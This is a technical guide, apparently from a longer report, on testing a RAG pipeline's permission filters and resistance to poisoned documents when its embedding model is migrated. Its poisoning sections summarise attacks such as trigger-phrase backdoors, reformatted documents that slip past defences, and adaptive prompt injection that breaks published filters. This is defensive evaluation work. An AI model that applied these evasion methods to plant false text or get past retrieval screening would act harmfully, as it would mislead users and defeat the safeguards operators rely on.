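The best place to inspect the chunks is just before the pipeline builds the prompt, after every filter, cache, reranker and expansion step. The test records each chunk's identifier, text and permission label, along with the user and the read path. Ordinary code can then check whether the user is allowed to read each chunk, so no language model has to judge the result.

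Checks on answers are less dependable. *RAG-TESTER* (2026) used a language model to judge answers from 24 configurations of language and embedding models. The judge's precision was 80.6 percent, so about one in five of the failures it reported was a false alarm. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a support assistant at a government agency whose developers separated fixed checks on retrieval from checks on generated answers. When they replaced the embedding model, none of the fixed checks got worse. Seven of the 27 checks failed overall, which the developers attributed to normal variation in a small language model's answers. They could easily have dismissed a leak that appeared only in an answer as the same variation.

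### Why a refusal is not a pass

Suppose the engineer asks about the legal department's negotiating position and the assistant replies, "I can't share that memo." A test that checks only the answer would pass, even though the filter failed to keep the memo out of the prompt and the reply told the engineer that the memo exists.

A permission test that passes once may fail on the next attempt. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), which tests whether language models follow access rules, warns that the same question can get different answers depending on its phrasing. In its opening example, a model rightly gives a medical summary to a clinician but also gives it to an office clerk. Results can also vary between identical runs. In *SudoBench* (2026), which measures whether AI agents respect the limits of their authority, a single run's score differed from the five-run average by a mean of 3.0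 points across five models.

AppSec Labs, which tests application security, reports a finding when a model refuses to repeat text it clearly received, or declines but names the source. Patel (2026), in *What is the first thing you would test in a RAG application*, adds that the citations beside an answer can show titles, authors and previews of documents the model won't discuss. A new language model might disclose what the old one withheld. A working filter avoids this risk, since an assistant can't disclose a record it never received. The design of *Privacy Conductor* uses this principle.

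Teams that use a hosted product often can't see the retrieved chunks, but they can still ask questions that the assistant could answer only from a forbidden document. This may reveal a leak, but an answer that leaks nothing is weak evidence that no forbidden chunks were retrieved.

### Comparing every label with the source

The most thorough test needs no searches. It compares every label in the new index with the permissions now in force in the source system:

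1. Export every chunk's identifier, source document, position in that document and label.
2. Fetch each document's current readers from the source system itself, because the old index and the migration's export may both be out of date.
3. Convert the labels and the source permissions to the same form, with every group expanded into its members.
4. Compare the two sets of people for every chunk.

If L is the set of people the label admits and S is the set the source system admits, the test requires

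L ⊆ S

Anyone in L but not in S can read text they shouldn't, and this must not happen for any chunk. Anyone in S but not in L has lost access, which is also a fault but not a leak. When a chunk contains several parts with different readers, S includes only the people who may read every part.

The conversion in step 3 needs care. Microsoft's SharePoint pipeline stores ID numbers that stay the same when someone renames a group (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft says Azure AI Search also accepts "all" or "none" in place of a list of IDs. A comparison program that treated "all" as an unknown group with no members would pass a chunk that everyone can read. Microsoft warns that if an item has more permission entries than the service allows, the search might not enforce the extra ones, so items above the limit also need a search test.

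Permissions can change while the comparison runs, so the program should check each mismatch again a few minutes later. NHIMG, which publishes on identity security, treats frequent mismatches as a sign that the control isn't working. Before a release, a single mismatch is reason enough to investigate if it gives someone access that the source denies.

The same export shows whether the right documents are in the index:

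- **Deleted documents** still have chunks in the index but no longer exist in the source.
- **Orphaned chunks** have no valid link to a source document, so the program can't look up who may read them.
- **Duplicates** can appear when an interrupted job leaves an old copy beside the new one. A later permission change may then reach only one of them.

To find duplicates, the program can look for chunks with identical text and different labels. Some duplicates will be legitimate, such as a price list that two departments each keep, so a person has to review them. Comparing totals isn't enough, because they still match if three deleted documents remain and three new ones are missing.

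### Canary documents and a matrix of users

Correct labels protect documents only if the search filters by them. To test this, a team plants canary documents, which are invented files with unique facts and markers. A canary in the legal folder might state that the Marrowby pontoon contract has a break fee of $41,730. A tester then logs in as the engineer and asks, "What is the break fee for the Marrowby pontoon?" Only the forbidden document contains the answer, so a search without a filter should rank it near the top.

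The canaries should enter the index through the same import, chunking and labelling programs as real documents. If a tester writes a chunk straight into the index with the right label, the test skips the steps that a migration is most likely to break.

Each canary goes with several test users to form a matrix of expected results:

| Canary's location | Engineer | Lawyer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
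| Staff handbook | Found | Found | Absent |
| Legal folder | Absent | Found | Absent |
| Engineering folder | Found | Absent | Absent |
| Contractor's project folder | Found | Absent | Found |

"Absent" means the canary doesn't appear, though other permitted chunks may. Every row has at least one user who should find the canary. If the lawyer can't find the legal canary either, its absence from the engineer's results doesn't show that the permissions work, because it may never have entered the index. Arceo and Narsing tested their access rules with a matrix of 48 cases, and all gave the right decision.

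The test should check the returned text for the marker as well as checking the label, because a mislabeled chunk looks permitted. Every paragraph of the canary needs the marker so that each chunk contains it. AppSec Labs recommends varying the wording of the questions. Some should use the invented name, which suits keyword search, and others should describe the contract in ordinary words, which suits vector search.

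A test also has to use the same access controls as the live system. A guest post on Docker's blog recommends running a real, disposable copy of the authorization service during tests instead of a mock, whose programmed replies would stay correct even if the real service's rules no longer worked. Patel recommends checking that the application's database account can't bypass row-level security. A test that connects through a more restricted account wouldn't detect that the application's own account can bypass it.

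Patel, whose company sells such tests, reports that the company's most common critical finding is permission filters that run on the client, run inconsistently, or separate documents in the index without restricting the query. The matrix should therefore include requests in which the engineer's application sets the legal department as a search condition. The server should ignore that condition or reject the request.

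### Repeating the matrix over every read path

A clean result for vector search says little about the other ways text can reach the prompt. Several of them need their own preparation:

| Read path | Preparation | The test fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Ask for the legal canary by its invented name | The engineer's keyword results include it |
| Lookup by identifier | Supply the legal canary's identifier as the engineer | The system returns its text |
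| Cache | Ask as the lawyer, then repeat and reword the question as the engineer | The engineer receives the lawyer's chunks or answer |
| Neighbouring text | Place a permitted canary beside a forbidden one in the same document | A search for the first also brings in the second |
| Linked documents | Link a permitted canary to a forbidden one | The search follows the link |
| Summaries and extracted facts | Let the pipeline process the legal canary | Its marker appears in text the engineer may read |

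The cache test works only if nobody clears the cache between the two users. AppSec Labs also suggests testing simultaneous sessions and sessions that a user resumes after a break.

Within a read path, permissions can also fail for only some types of query. According to NVD's *CVE-2020-7020*, some complex queries in Elasticsearch versions before 6.8.13 and 7.9.2 didn't preserve document permissions, and could reveal that hidden documents existed. Tests that used only simple searches would have missed this, so testers should include every combination of filters, sorting and search types that the application can send.

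The last row of the table reflects a fault that *Entity-Collision* (Deng, 2026) describes in Engram, Deng's open-source memory system for AI assistants. Engram used a language model to extract facts from users' private notes, but saved each fact without an owner. It treated text with no owner as shared, so one user could find facts from another user's notes. The original notes were still private, so a test that searched only for them would have passed. Deng fixed the fault by copying the owner of each note to its facts, before any outside users were exposed.

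### Searches that must return nothing

**Missing labels.** Testers index one canary with no label, another with an empty list of readers and a third whose label names a group that doesn't exist. No ordinary user should receive any of them. Public documents need an explicit value, because if a blank label also means "public", as it does in Engram, a document that everyone may read is indistinguishable from one whose label went missing.

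**Revoked access.** A tester gives a user access to a canary and confirms that the user's search finds it, which may also fill a cache. The tester then withdraws the access in the source system and repeats the search. The team should test removal from the document's access list and removal from a group separately, since different programs may process them.

How soon the canary must disappear from results depends on the system. A search that relies on stored permissions, such as Microsoft's for indexed SharePoint files, can keep returning the canary until it receives the permission change. AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes a service for OneDrive files that copies permissions at each crawl but also verifies the user's permissions at query time. If company policy allows an hour's delay, the test should run just after the hour and count any appearance of the canary as a violation.

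Testers send searches with no user identity, with an expired login, with a deleted account's login, and with only the application's own credentials. For indexes with sensitivity labels, Microsoft requires both the application's role and a token that identifies the user. If a rewritten search program fails to pass on that token, the search should return an error or no results, and never fall back on the application's broader permissions. A service for the general public can use an explicit visitor identity with its own permissions.

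### Permitted users must still find their documents

A system that returns nothing to anyone would pass every test for leaks. The "Found" entries in the matrix guard against this, and a team should add questions about ordinary documents that each user may read. Arceo and Narsing ran 300 such questions in each configuration, along with 300 about forbidden documents.

These failures can be hard to see. AWS notes that when its service has the wrong permission settings, it omits documents without reporting an error. If the connection to SharePoint lacks a required permission, the service denies every document. Han and colleagues observe that the harm can be serious, because a doctor's search that misses a permitted record could lead to a different treatment.

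When the candidate misses a document that the baseline found, looking it up by identifier as the same user helps to find the cause. If the lookup works, its permission label is probably correct and the new model may have ranked the document too low. If the lookup fails, the permission data is more likely the cause. The test users should include someone who can access very few documents, because approximate search with a filter is most likely to miss results for them.

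### How much 300 clean searches prove

If the true leakage rate is p, the chance that n independent probes all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. It works for n above 30. The table also shows how often a test would miss a leakage rate of 0.2 percent, the rate Budigi and Sirigiri measured with simulated bugs:

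| Clean probes | Upper 95% limit on the leakage rate | Chance of missing a rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.2% |

If 300 probes produce no leaks, the true leak rate could still be close to 1 percent. In a company that runs 10,000 similar searches a day, that would mean about 100 leaks daily. Even after 3,000 probes with no leaks, there could still be ten a day. A slightly more cautious method set out by the University of York puts the upper limit on the rate for 300 probes at 1.2 percent.

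The calculation assumes independent probes, and rewordings of one question aren't independent. If there are m wordings per canary and their results have a correlation of ρ, then n probes are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 canaries, 30 wordings each and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 probes are worth only about 194, and the limit rises from 0.1 to 1.5 percent. A test with no leaks can't reveal the correlation, so the safest assumption is that each canary counts once. More canaries in different folders are therefore worth more than extra wordings.

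The limit also applies only to searches like the ones in the test. Three thousand clean vector searches don't test whether the keyword search has a filter. A single well-chosen canary question would probably reveal a missing filter. Large numbers of probes are most useful for finding rare faults, such as a few wrong labels or an error that occurs only when two requests coincide.

The full comparison catches wrong labels far more reliably than a sample. If 40 of 200,000 chunks have labels that are too open, a random sample of 3,000 chunks has about a 55 percent chance of missing all 40, while the full comparison finds every one. Searches would do even worse than the sample, because a chunk must also rank highly before a tester sees it.

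A test that compares permission labels in the index with permissions in the source system can't detect a search that ignores the labels, or a login system that wrongly puts an engineer in the legal group. It also misses copies of text in caches outside the index, and permissions that change after the test finishes. If someone shared a file too widely in the source system, the label will match that mistake and the test will pass.

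### Testing for non-interference

A stricter test checks non-interference, the requirement that hidden text changes nothing a user can observe. It runs in five steps:

1. Build an index that contains only documents the engineer may read.
2. Run a set of questions as the engineer and record the chunks, their order, the number of results and the scores.
3. Add documents the engineer may not read, including some on the same subjects, and run the questions again.
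4. Change the forbidden documents, then delete them, repeating the questions each time.
5. Switch the permission filter off and confirm that the results change.

The first four steps should give identical results. The last step is a control to check that the forbidden documents would affect the search if permissions didn't exclude them. If they wouldn't, the test would pass even with broken permissions.

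Deng's tests of Engram work this way. They caught a fault in query expansion, a feature that runs a first search, picks out common names in the results and adds them to the question. The first search included other users' private notes. When one user had 20 private notes about "Apollo", a second user's own Apollo note moved up a place in the second user's results. No private text appeared, so the leakage rate would have been zero, but four of the seven test cases failed. All seven passed after Deng restricted the first search to permitted notes.

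Checking only the final results can miss such faults. In another test, 15 forbidden notes reached Engram's reranker, but the user's results happened to stay in the same order because the reranker could change scores only slightly. Deng caught the fault by inspecting the reranker's input. In the worst case for a third fault, forbidden notes filled the candidate list and a user with matching notes got no results.

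Some products can't pass the full test, including Elasticsearch, which has the scoring leak that Espiritu and Cash exploited. According to Elastic's *Security limitations*, a restricted user can also learn how many hidden documents contain a given word. A failed test deserves attention even if no forbidden chunk comes back. Hiding the scores helps, but hidden documents can still affect the order of results, so the team may need separate indexes for separate groups.

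Engram now removes forbidden notes from the keyword results and renumbers the rest before merging the lists. The keyword scores that determine those ranks still depend on everyone's notes, although Deng considers the change enough because the merging formula uses only ranks. For example, a user with one note about Apollo and one about Beta might search for "Apollo Beta". If other users add many private notes about Apollo, that word becomes less distinctive and the Beta note may move into first place. The test questions should therefore contain several words, and some sets of forbidden documents should repeat only one of them.

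Approximate vector search can return slightly different results when the same index is built twice. Testers can therefore run exact search first and require identical results with and without the forbidden documents. They can then build the approximate index several times from unchanged documents to measure how much the results vary. If adding forbidden documents changes the results by more than that, it suggests those documents are influencing the search.

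### A salary table in the staff handbook

Suppose the company's intranet assembles its staff handbook from separate pages. All staff may read the pages on pay reviews and expenses, but only human resources (HR) may read the salary table between them:

| Words in the handbook | Page | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3,110 | Pay reviews | All staff |
| 3,111 to 3,410 | Salary table, 30 rows of ten words | HR |
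| From 3,411 | Expenses | All staff |

The old program split the handbook at page boundaries. The new one splits it every 400 words, without overlap, and gives each chunk the access label of the page where it starts. The eighth chunk, words 2,801 to 3,200, contains the end of the page on pay reviews and the first nine rows of the salary table. Its label comes from the pay review page, which all staff can read, so an engineer who asks how pay reviews work can now receive nine salaries.

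Suppose a chunk starts on a page everyone may read and continues onto a page only HR may read. If the chunking program labels the chunk using only the first page, the label admits everyone. The full label comparison catches this error if it uses the chunk's position to find every page the chunk covers. If it looks up only the page where the chunk starts, it repeats the chunking program's mistake and passes.

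A canary can also catch the fault if it is in the right row. An invented job in row 5 falls in the eighth chunk, so a test that searches the returned text for the job title will find it, though a test that checks only labels will still pass. An invented job in row 20 falls in the ninth chunk, which starts inside the table and has the HR label, so the engineer never receives it. Canaries therefore belong at both ends of each restricted part, since overlap can also copy the last rows into the next chunk.

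The ninth chunk has the opposite fault, because it contains the first 190 words of the expenses page, which the engineer is allowed to read but no longer can. A test that runs a question about the opening of that page as a permitted user catches this.

The position-based comparison is the most reliable of these tests because it doesn't depend on choosing the right row or question. But it relies on the intranet's separate permissions for each page. If the handbook were a single file open to all staff, the comparison would show no errors, and HR would have to restrict the salary table at the source.

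## Tests that poisoned text has not become easier to retrieve

A poisoning test runs the same questions and planted documents through both configurations and checks whether the candidate retrieves the planted documents more often than the baseline. It can't require a rate of zero, as a permission test does, because the baseline already retrieves some of them.

### What to measure at each stage

Suppose testers plant a notice in the supplier folder that falsely says suppliers may raise prices after seven days. They then ask the engineer's question about notice periods. Each stage of the pipeline offers something to measure:

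| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Whether a planted chunk enters the top-k | Movement that doesn't cross the cut |
| Rank | The position of the best planted chunk | How close the competing scores are |
| Score margin | The best planted chunk's score minus the best clean chunk's | Changes in the scale of the scores |
| Evidence displaced | Whether chunks with the right answer drop out | Whether the language model would have used them |
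| Attack success | Whether the answer makes the false claim | Weaknesses that the current language model hides |

If the notice moves from 40th place to seventh and k is six, exposure stays the same, but a slightly larger k would now include it. Testers can see such movement only if they search deeper than the live system does, perhaps to the top 100.

The score margin shows how easily the order could change. A positive margin means that the planted chunk outranks every clean one, whichever embedding model is used, but the size of the margin can't be compared across models.

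Displaced evidence matters because a language model given both the handbook and the false notice can at least detect the conflict. Sung and colleagues sort retrieval results into four groups, according to whether they contain relevant evidence, poisoned text, both or neither. In one of their tests, the retriever returned poisoned text for every question, but for 55 percent of questions it also returned a relevant document.

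Changing the chunking makes it harder to count how often poisoned text is retrieved. A planted document may be split into four chunks, only one of which contains the false claim. Testers should therefore record whether that chunk reaches the prompt, as well as whether any part of the document does.

Retrieval and answers need separate scores because one can change without the other. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack called AgentPoison, which tries to make a system refuse questions that contain a trigger phrase. Retrieval of the planted texts was perfect on three datasets. The attack succeeded for every question on HotpotQA and MS MARCO, but for none on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. A team that measured only answers on BoolQ would have concluded that its search was safe.

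If a release changes both the language model and retrieval, testers can save the chunks that the old and new configurations retrieve and give both sets to the same language model. Any difference in the answers then comes from retrieval.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

The simplest way to score an answer is to look for the attacker's false answer in the text. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, show how badly this can go wrong. They planted one false passage per question for 100 HotpotQA questions and compared a system with and without TrustRAG, a defence that filters suspicious passages and tries to resolve contradictions:

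| Scoring method | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| The answer contains the false answer | 60 | 60 |
| A language model judges that the answer endorses it | 35 | 11 |

When the researchers scored answers by text matching, TrustRAG appeared to prevent 20 successful attacks and introduce 20 new ones. They read those 40 pairs of answers and found that 16 of the preventions were real, but only six of the new attacks were. In the other 14 supposed new attacks, the answer mentioned the false claim to question or reject it.

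The judge marked 9 of the undefended answers and 10 of the defended ones as uncertain. In a blind check of 95 outputs, its labels matched human labels on 64, and nearly all the mismatches were outputs it had marked uncertain. Testers should report answers marked uncertain separately and read a sample of them.

17 of the 100 HotpotQA questions produced the "false" answer without any poisoning, so testers need to run both the baseline and the candidate with and without the planted documents. Comparing only the differences between the poisoned and clean rates can hide a problem. With TrustRAG, the difference shrank by 12 points even though the poisoned rate hadn't changed, because there were more text matches on the clean collection.

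A further run can confirm that the planted chunks caused the false answers. The testers remove those chunks from the prompt, leave everything else in place and ask again. In the undefended system, poisoning had turned 46 answers into matches for the false answer, and 45 of them stopped matching it when the chunks were removed.

### How a frozen attack set can reassure falsely

A frozen attack set is a collection of planted documents that a team reuses for every release. Because the documents were written for a particular configuration, they may fail against a new one even if it is no safer. An adaptive attack avoids this problem because testers build a new one for each configuration they test.

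Let E(c, a) be the exposure of configuration c to attack a. The baseline is B and the candidate is C. Testers build attack a_B against the baseline and, with the same effort, a_C against the candidate. The two methods then measure different things:

frozen comparison: E(C, a_B) − E(B, a_B)

adaptive comparison: E(C, a_C) − E(B, a_B)

Suppose the old attack has 38 percent exposure in the baseline and 4 percent in the candidate, while an attack rebuilt for the candidate reaches 45 percent. Exposure then falls by 34 percentage points in the frozen comparison but rises by 7 in the adaptive one. In practice, text tuned to one embedding model mostly fails on others. Nie and colleagues also found that older attacks became far less effective in a pipeline with chunking and reranking, while an attack designed for both still worked.

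Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, tested their own defence against original and reformatted attack documents. The defence screens documents as they enter the store, reorders search results by trust, and has three language models check the answer. It cut the success rate of the published PoisonedRAG documents on NQ from 79 to 1 percent. When the researchers changed only the formatting of these documents, all 500 got past the initial screening, and the attack succeeded for 62 percent of questions with the defence and 56 percent without it. Reformatting did weaken the attack on the undefended system, where the original documents had succeeded for 79 percent of questions. But a team that tested only with the original documents would have reported almost complete protection.

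Research on defences against hidden instructions supports the same conclusion. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. With one language model, the average success rate was 21.7 percent for the fixed attacks and 41.8 percent for the adaptive ones. The gap was about half as large with another model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 defences, most of them with success rates above 90 percent, although the rates originally reported for most were near zero. These studies didn't change a search configuration, so they support the general argument but provide little evidence of the size of the effect in RAG.

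Some defences have held up against attacks adapted to them. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) describes RAGDefender, a filter that looks for clusters of similar passages, and reports that it cut attack success from 97 to 15 percent even when the attacker planted twice as many passages and made them less alike. In *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), an adapted document passed the filter about as often as an ordinary one (12.6 against 12.3 percent in one test) and did less harm when it got through. In both cases the developers of the defence also designed the attack, and someone else might have found a better attack.

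RAGDefender did less well in an outside test. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) ran its released code on the top five results for NQ questions. RAGDefender removed 71 percent of the planted passages when they contained the question and 60 percent when they didn't.

A rise in exposure on a frozen set is therefore good evidence of a regression. A fall is much weaker evidence of improvement.

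### The case for keeping a frozen set

Adaptive attacks take so much computation that *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) tested them on only 20 questions per dataset. With so few questions, a team could detect only very large changes. But it can run tests with a frozen set of several hundred documents overnight for every release.

A frozen set also makes the test repeatable. If an adaptive attack does better against this year's candidate than against last year's, the configuration may be weaker or the tester may be more skilful. When the documents are identical, any difference beyond random variation must come from the configuration.

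Frozen documents also represent the real threat of text that an outsider planted before a migration and never updated. A lower exposure rate on the frozen set suggests that this old text poses less risk, but it is weak evidence about what the same outsider could plant later.

### Using both kinds of attack

The testers work in an isolated copy of the pipeline with its own indexes, caches and logins, and no way for planted text to reach the live store. The false claims should be harmless inventions that testers can easily search for and delete afterwards.

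The copy should hold the organization's own documents, all of them if possible. Results on public datasets won't transfer, because attack success depends heavily on how much correct text the collection holds. Testers should take the questions from real use and run them as ordinary users with the permission filters on, since the filters affect where planted documents rank.

Testers then run the frozen set against both configurations. For the adaptive part, someone builds attacks against the candidate and the baseline, with an equal, fixed budget for each. The budget should limit working time, planted documents and queries. Kumar and Sahaym, for example, allowed their adaptive attacker at most 500 queries per document. Testers should then try the attacks on questions that the builder hasn't seen, unless the team is worried specifically about attackers who know the exact question.

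Both parts need several families of attack:

| Attack family | Why to include it |
|---|---|
| Plain false statement | It uses no trick that a filter could recognize |
| Text that repeats the question | It works against keyword search and many embedding models |
| Text tuned to one embedding model | It reacts most strongly to a change of model |
| Text designed for chunking and reranking | It shows what a prepared attacker could do |
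| Text aimed at a whole topic | The attacker doesn't need to know the exact question |

The same change can affect these families differently. Chunking weakened the older attacks in Nie and colleagues' tests, but Chen and colleagues found that it raised exposure to their topic-level attack by 0.3 to 1.1 points. A team that tests only one family may misjudge the effect of a chunking change.

If testers plant all the documents at once, a document meant for one question may turn up for another. In one of Sung and colleagues' tests, 80 percent of questions retrieved their own planted documents, but 97 percent retrieved at least one planted document. Testers can tag each planted document with its target question and use a search filter to exclude those planted for other questions. In an approximate index, the excluded documents may still affect the search slightly.

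### A paired comparison

Suppose a team runs 200 probes, each consisting of a question and its planted documents. The baseline exposes 40 and the candidate 58:

| | Exposed in candidate | Safe in candidate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exposed in baseline** | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| **Safe in baseline** | 26 | 134 | 160 |
| **Total** | 58 | 142 | 200 |

The 166 probes with the same result in both configurations don't help to show which is worse. The evidence is in the other 34, of which 26 are newly exposed and 8 newly safe. If the change made no difference, each of the 34 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 34 fair tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 8:

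p = 2 × [C(34, 0) + C(34, 1) + … + C(34, 8)] / 2³⁴ ≈ 0.003

C(34, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from 34. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about three times in a thousand, so the candidate is very probably worse on probes of this kind. A test that ignored the pairing and compared 40 out of 200 with 58 out of 200 would give a p-value of about 0.04, which is much weaker evidence.

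The team also needs to know how large the rise is. With n probes, b newly exposed and c newly safe, the rise is (b − c)/n and its standard error is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here the rise is 9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.4 to 14.6 points.

The two groups of changed probes are worth examining even when the totals match. In Dahal and Xiong's comparison by text matching, 20 changes in each direction gave a p-value of 1, although 40 of the 100 questions had changed. A company's team would want to know, for example, if the 20 newly exposed questions in its test all concerned payments to suppliers.

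The McNemar test assumes that probes are independent. Dahal and Xiong calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole groups of ten questions, because the questions in each group shared planted passages. The same approach applies if one planted document accounts for 15 of the 26 newly exposed probes, because those 15 are closer to one piece of evidence than to 15 independent pieces.

#### How many probes are enough

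The number depends on the smallest rise the team wants to detect and on how many probes change at all. The table assumes, as in the example, that 17 percent of probes change in one direction or the other. It gives the approximate number needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise at the usual 5 percent significance level:

| True rise in exposure | Probes needed |
|---|---|
| 9 points | 160 |
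| 5 points | 530 |
| 3 points | 1,480 |

Small regressions are therefore expensive to find, and a test with 20 adaptive probes can't rule out even a fairly large one.

#### Setting a tolerated margin

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the candidate is safe. Suppose 12 of 200 probes become exposed and 8 become safe. The p-value is about 0.5, but the confidence interval for the change in the share of exposed probes runs from a fall of 2.4 percentage points to a rise of 6.4.

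A better rule is to set a margin, the largest tolerable rise, before the test and pass the candidate only if the whole interval lies below it. With a margin of 5 points, this result is inconclusive. If 800 probes gave the same proportions, the upper limit would be 4.2 points and the candidate would pass. Setting the margin beforehand prevents a team under deadline pressure from choosing one to fit the results.

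Small rises can also add up. Five releases that each raise exposure by 3 points would all pass but together raise it by 15. Comparing each candidate with both the current baseline and an older reference release guards against this.

#### Many comparisons and random answers

A team that tests five attack families at four retrieval depths makes 20 comparisons. If nothing has changed and the comparisons are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of 0.0025. The regression in the worked example would then fall just short of significance.

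For a security test, that correction may be too strict, because missing a real regression usually does more harm than a false alarm. One compromise is to choose one or two main comparisons in advance and repeat any other test that gives a suspicious result, using fresh probes.

The language model's answers vary randomly between runs, although overall rates are often stable. Zhang and colleagues ran each test five times and found little variation. In *Trustworthy RAG* (2026), a detector's accuracy varied by only about half a point over five repeats. But individual answers can flip in both directions and cancel out in the total, which makes a paired comparison less sensitive.

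Running the baseline twice shows how many probe results change even when the pipeline stays the same. If many do, testers can generate several answers to each probe and count the majority result as a single result. Retrieval varies less between runs, so exposure usually gives a clearer comparison than attack success.

### Retuning detectors after an embedding change

Like any other similarity cut-off, the threshold of a detector that relies on similarity scores needs resetting when the embedding model changes. A team can retune a detector in four steps:

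1. Run ordinary questions through the candidate on a collection believed to be clean, and record the detector's scores.
2. Choose the threshold that would flag a tolerable share of them, such as 1 percent.
3. Measure the false alarm rate on a second set of clean questions.
4. Run the planted documents and measure how many the detector misses at that threshold.

The third step catches thresholds that don't work as intended. Kumar and Sahaym set one published detector to flag 1 percent of clean documents, but it flagged about 10 percent. Small samples make this problem worse because, with 500 clean questions, a 1 percent threshold depends on the five highest scores.

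Fixed thresholds can be even worse. TrustRAG's filtering stage uses preset values, and in the same study it removed 1.4 percent of clean documents from a medical collection but 66.5 percent from a financial one.

The fourth step should report misses at the threshold that the live system will use. Many papers instead report AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random planted document a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Kumar and Sahaym's results show why that isn't enough:

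| Detector and planted text | AUROC | Missed at the detector's own threshold | Missed after resetting to 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard, text includes the question | 0.953 | 19.1% | 21.6% |
| RAGuard, question removed | 0.758 | 76.3% | 79.6% |
| The researchers' own detector, text padded to normal length | 0.953 | 98.6% | 32.1% |

The first and last rows have the same AUROC, but the detector in the first row missed a fifth of the planted text and the one in the last row missed almost all of it. The detector in the last row could still tell most planted text from clean text, but its threshold was in the wrong place, so resetting the threshold recovered much of the protection. For RAGuard without the question, resetting didn't help because the detector had lost the clue it relied on. These experiments changed the planted text and kept the same embedding model, but changing the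 model could cause either failure.

Retuning also can't help a detector that works only against attacks that plant few passages. Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors that look for unusual patterns in the scores of the top five results. Each stopped 59 of 60 otherwise successful attacks on HotpotQA when one passage was planted per question, but none of 96 when five were planted. This is probably because one odd passage stands out among four ordinary ones, whereas five planted passages resemble each other. A detector test should therefore vary the number of planted passages.

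Some detectors do not depend on the embedding model. The detector in *Trustworthy RAG* checks whether the retrieved text supports the answer. Its accuracy with a Llama language model was 91 percent for every embedding model tested. It fell to 71 percent with a Qwen language model, because Qwen's more cautious wording set off false alarms. This detector needs retuning when the language model changes.

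### Defences fitted to the test

If developers adjust a defence until it passes a known attack set, they may tune it to recognize that particular set. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of RAG defences. At least eight used planted text that contained the target question word for word, and five used text with an unusual length or repeated passages. Twelve did not report the false alarm rate at the threshold they used.

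The researchers then wrote a trivial detector that mainly checks whether a document contains the question. On NQ it caught every planted document, with false alarms on 2.5 percent of clean ones. When they deleted the question from the planted documents, the detector missed 88 percent of them. 93 percent of the shortened documents still appeared in the search results for their target question.

They propose two checks on any attack set before it meets a defence:

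- **Containment** is the share of planted documents that contain the target question word for word.
- **Length overlap** is the share of planted documents whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean collection.

High containment or low overlap means that a defence could score well by using a clue that an attacker can easily remove. The checks are only a warning, as they predicted the wrong direction for 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence, and the study used only 40 test questions per collection. An attack set that passes both checks may still contain another such clue.

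Teams can reduce the risk by hiding part of the attack set from the people who tune the defences, and by replacing that part once those people have seen it. The adaptive attacks also help, provided that teams don't simply use the results as tuning data later.

### What the research tools cover

Researchers have released several tools for parts of this work:

| Tool | What it provides | What a team must add |
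|---|---|---|
| AlignedRAG-Eval (Dahal and Xiong) | Four matched runs per question, counts of changes in each direction, and saved answers for rescoring | Attacks on its own documents |
| RAG Security Bench (Zhang and colleagues) | 13 attacks, 7 defences, and separate scores for retrieval and answers | Its own documents and a paired comparison of releases |
| Profiling script (Kumar and Sahaym) | Containment and length checks on planted text | The searches, answers and comparison |
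| TriShieldRAG (Mohanty and colleagues) | A layered defence and a method for testing whether documents evade it | Other attack families and its own pipeline |

AlignedRAG-Eval, which developers can install as a Python package, comes closest to the paired test described here. However, it compares a system with and without a defence, and every defence in its experiments received the same retrieved passages. A team comparing two embedding models would have to save separate search results for each model.

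Xu and colleagues found no common software that lets testers plug any attack and any defence into every stage of a RAG pipeline. They propose a specification for one, but not a working program. They also list what each test result should record, including the attacker's knowledge and budget, the configuration under attack, whether the attack was adaptive, the effect on answer quality and speed, and the statistical uncertainty. A team that keeps these details can repeat the comparison at the next release, even with different testers.

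## Running the tests through a migration and deciding on release

Suppose the engineer's company uses text-embedding-3-small on Azure. Microsoft will retire that model there on April 15, 2027, so the company must re-embed its 200,000 chunks with another model. The old index becomes useless on the same day, because the system needs the old model to turn each new question into a vector it can search with. If the company switches on April 10, it has five days to find a serious fault and switch back to the old index.

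A safe migration has eight steps:

1. Record the baseline configuration and test it.
2. Build the new index beside the old one, and send every permission change and deletion to both.
3. Run the permission tests on the new index.
4. Replay real questions against both configurations.
5. Compare how easily planted text gets retrieved.
6. Move users to the new index in stages.
7. Watch the live results.
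8. Retire the old index and every copy of it.

If there is no deadline, the team should first ask whether the upgrade is worth making. Zhao and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what gain in search quality would be too small to matter. In three of their 13 main model pairs, the old and new models' recall differed by at most 0.001.

### Recording the baseline

The record should give exact values for everything that affects which chunks reach the prompt:

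- the embedding model's version and the similarity measure
- the chunking program, chunk size and overlap
- the source of the permission labels, and the filter's rule and position
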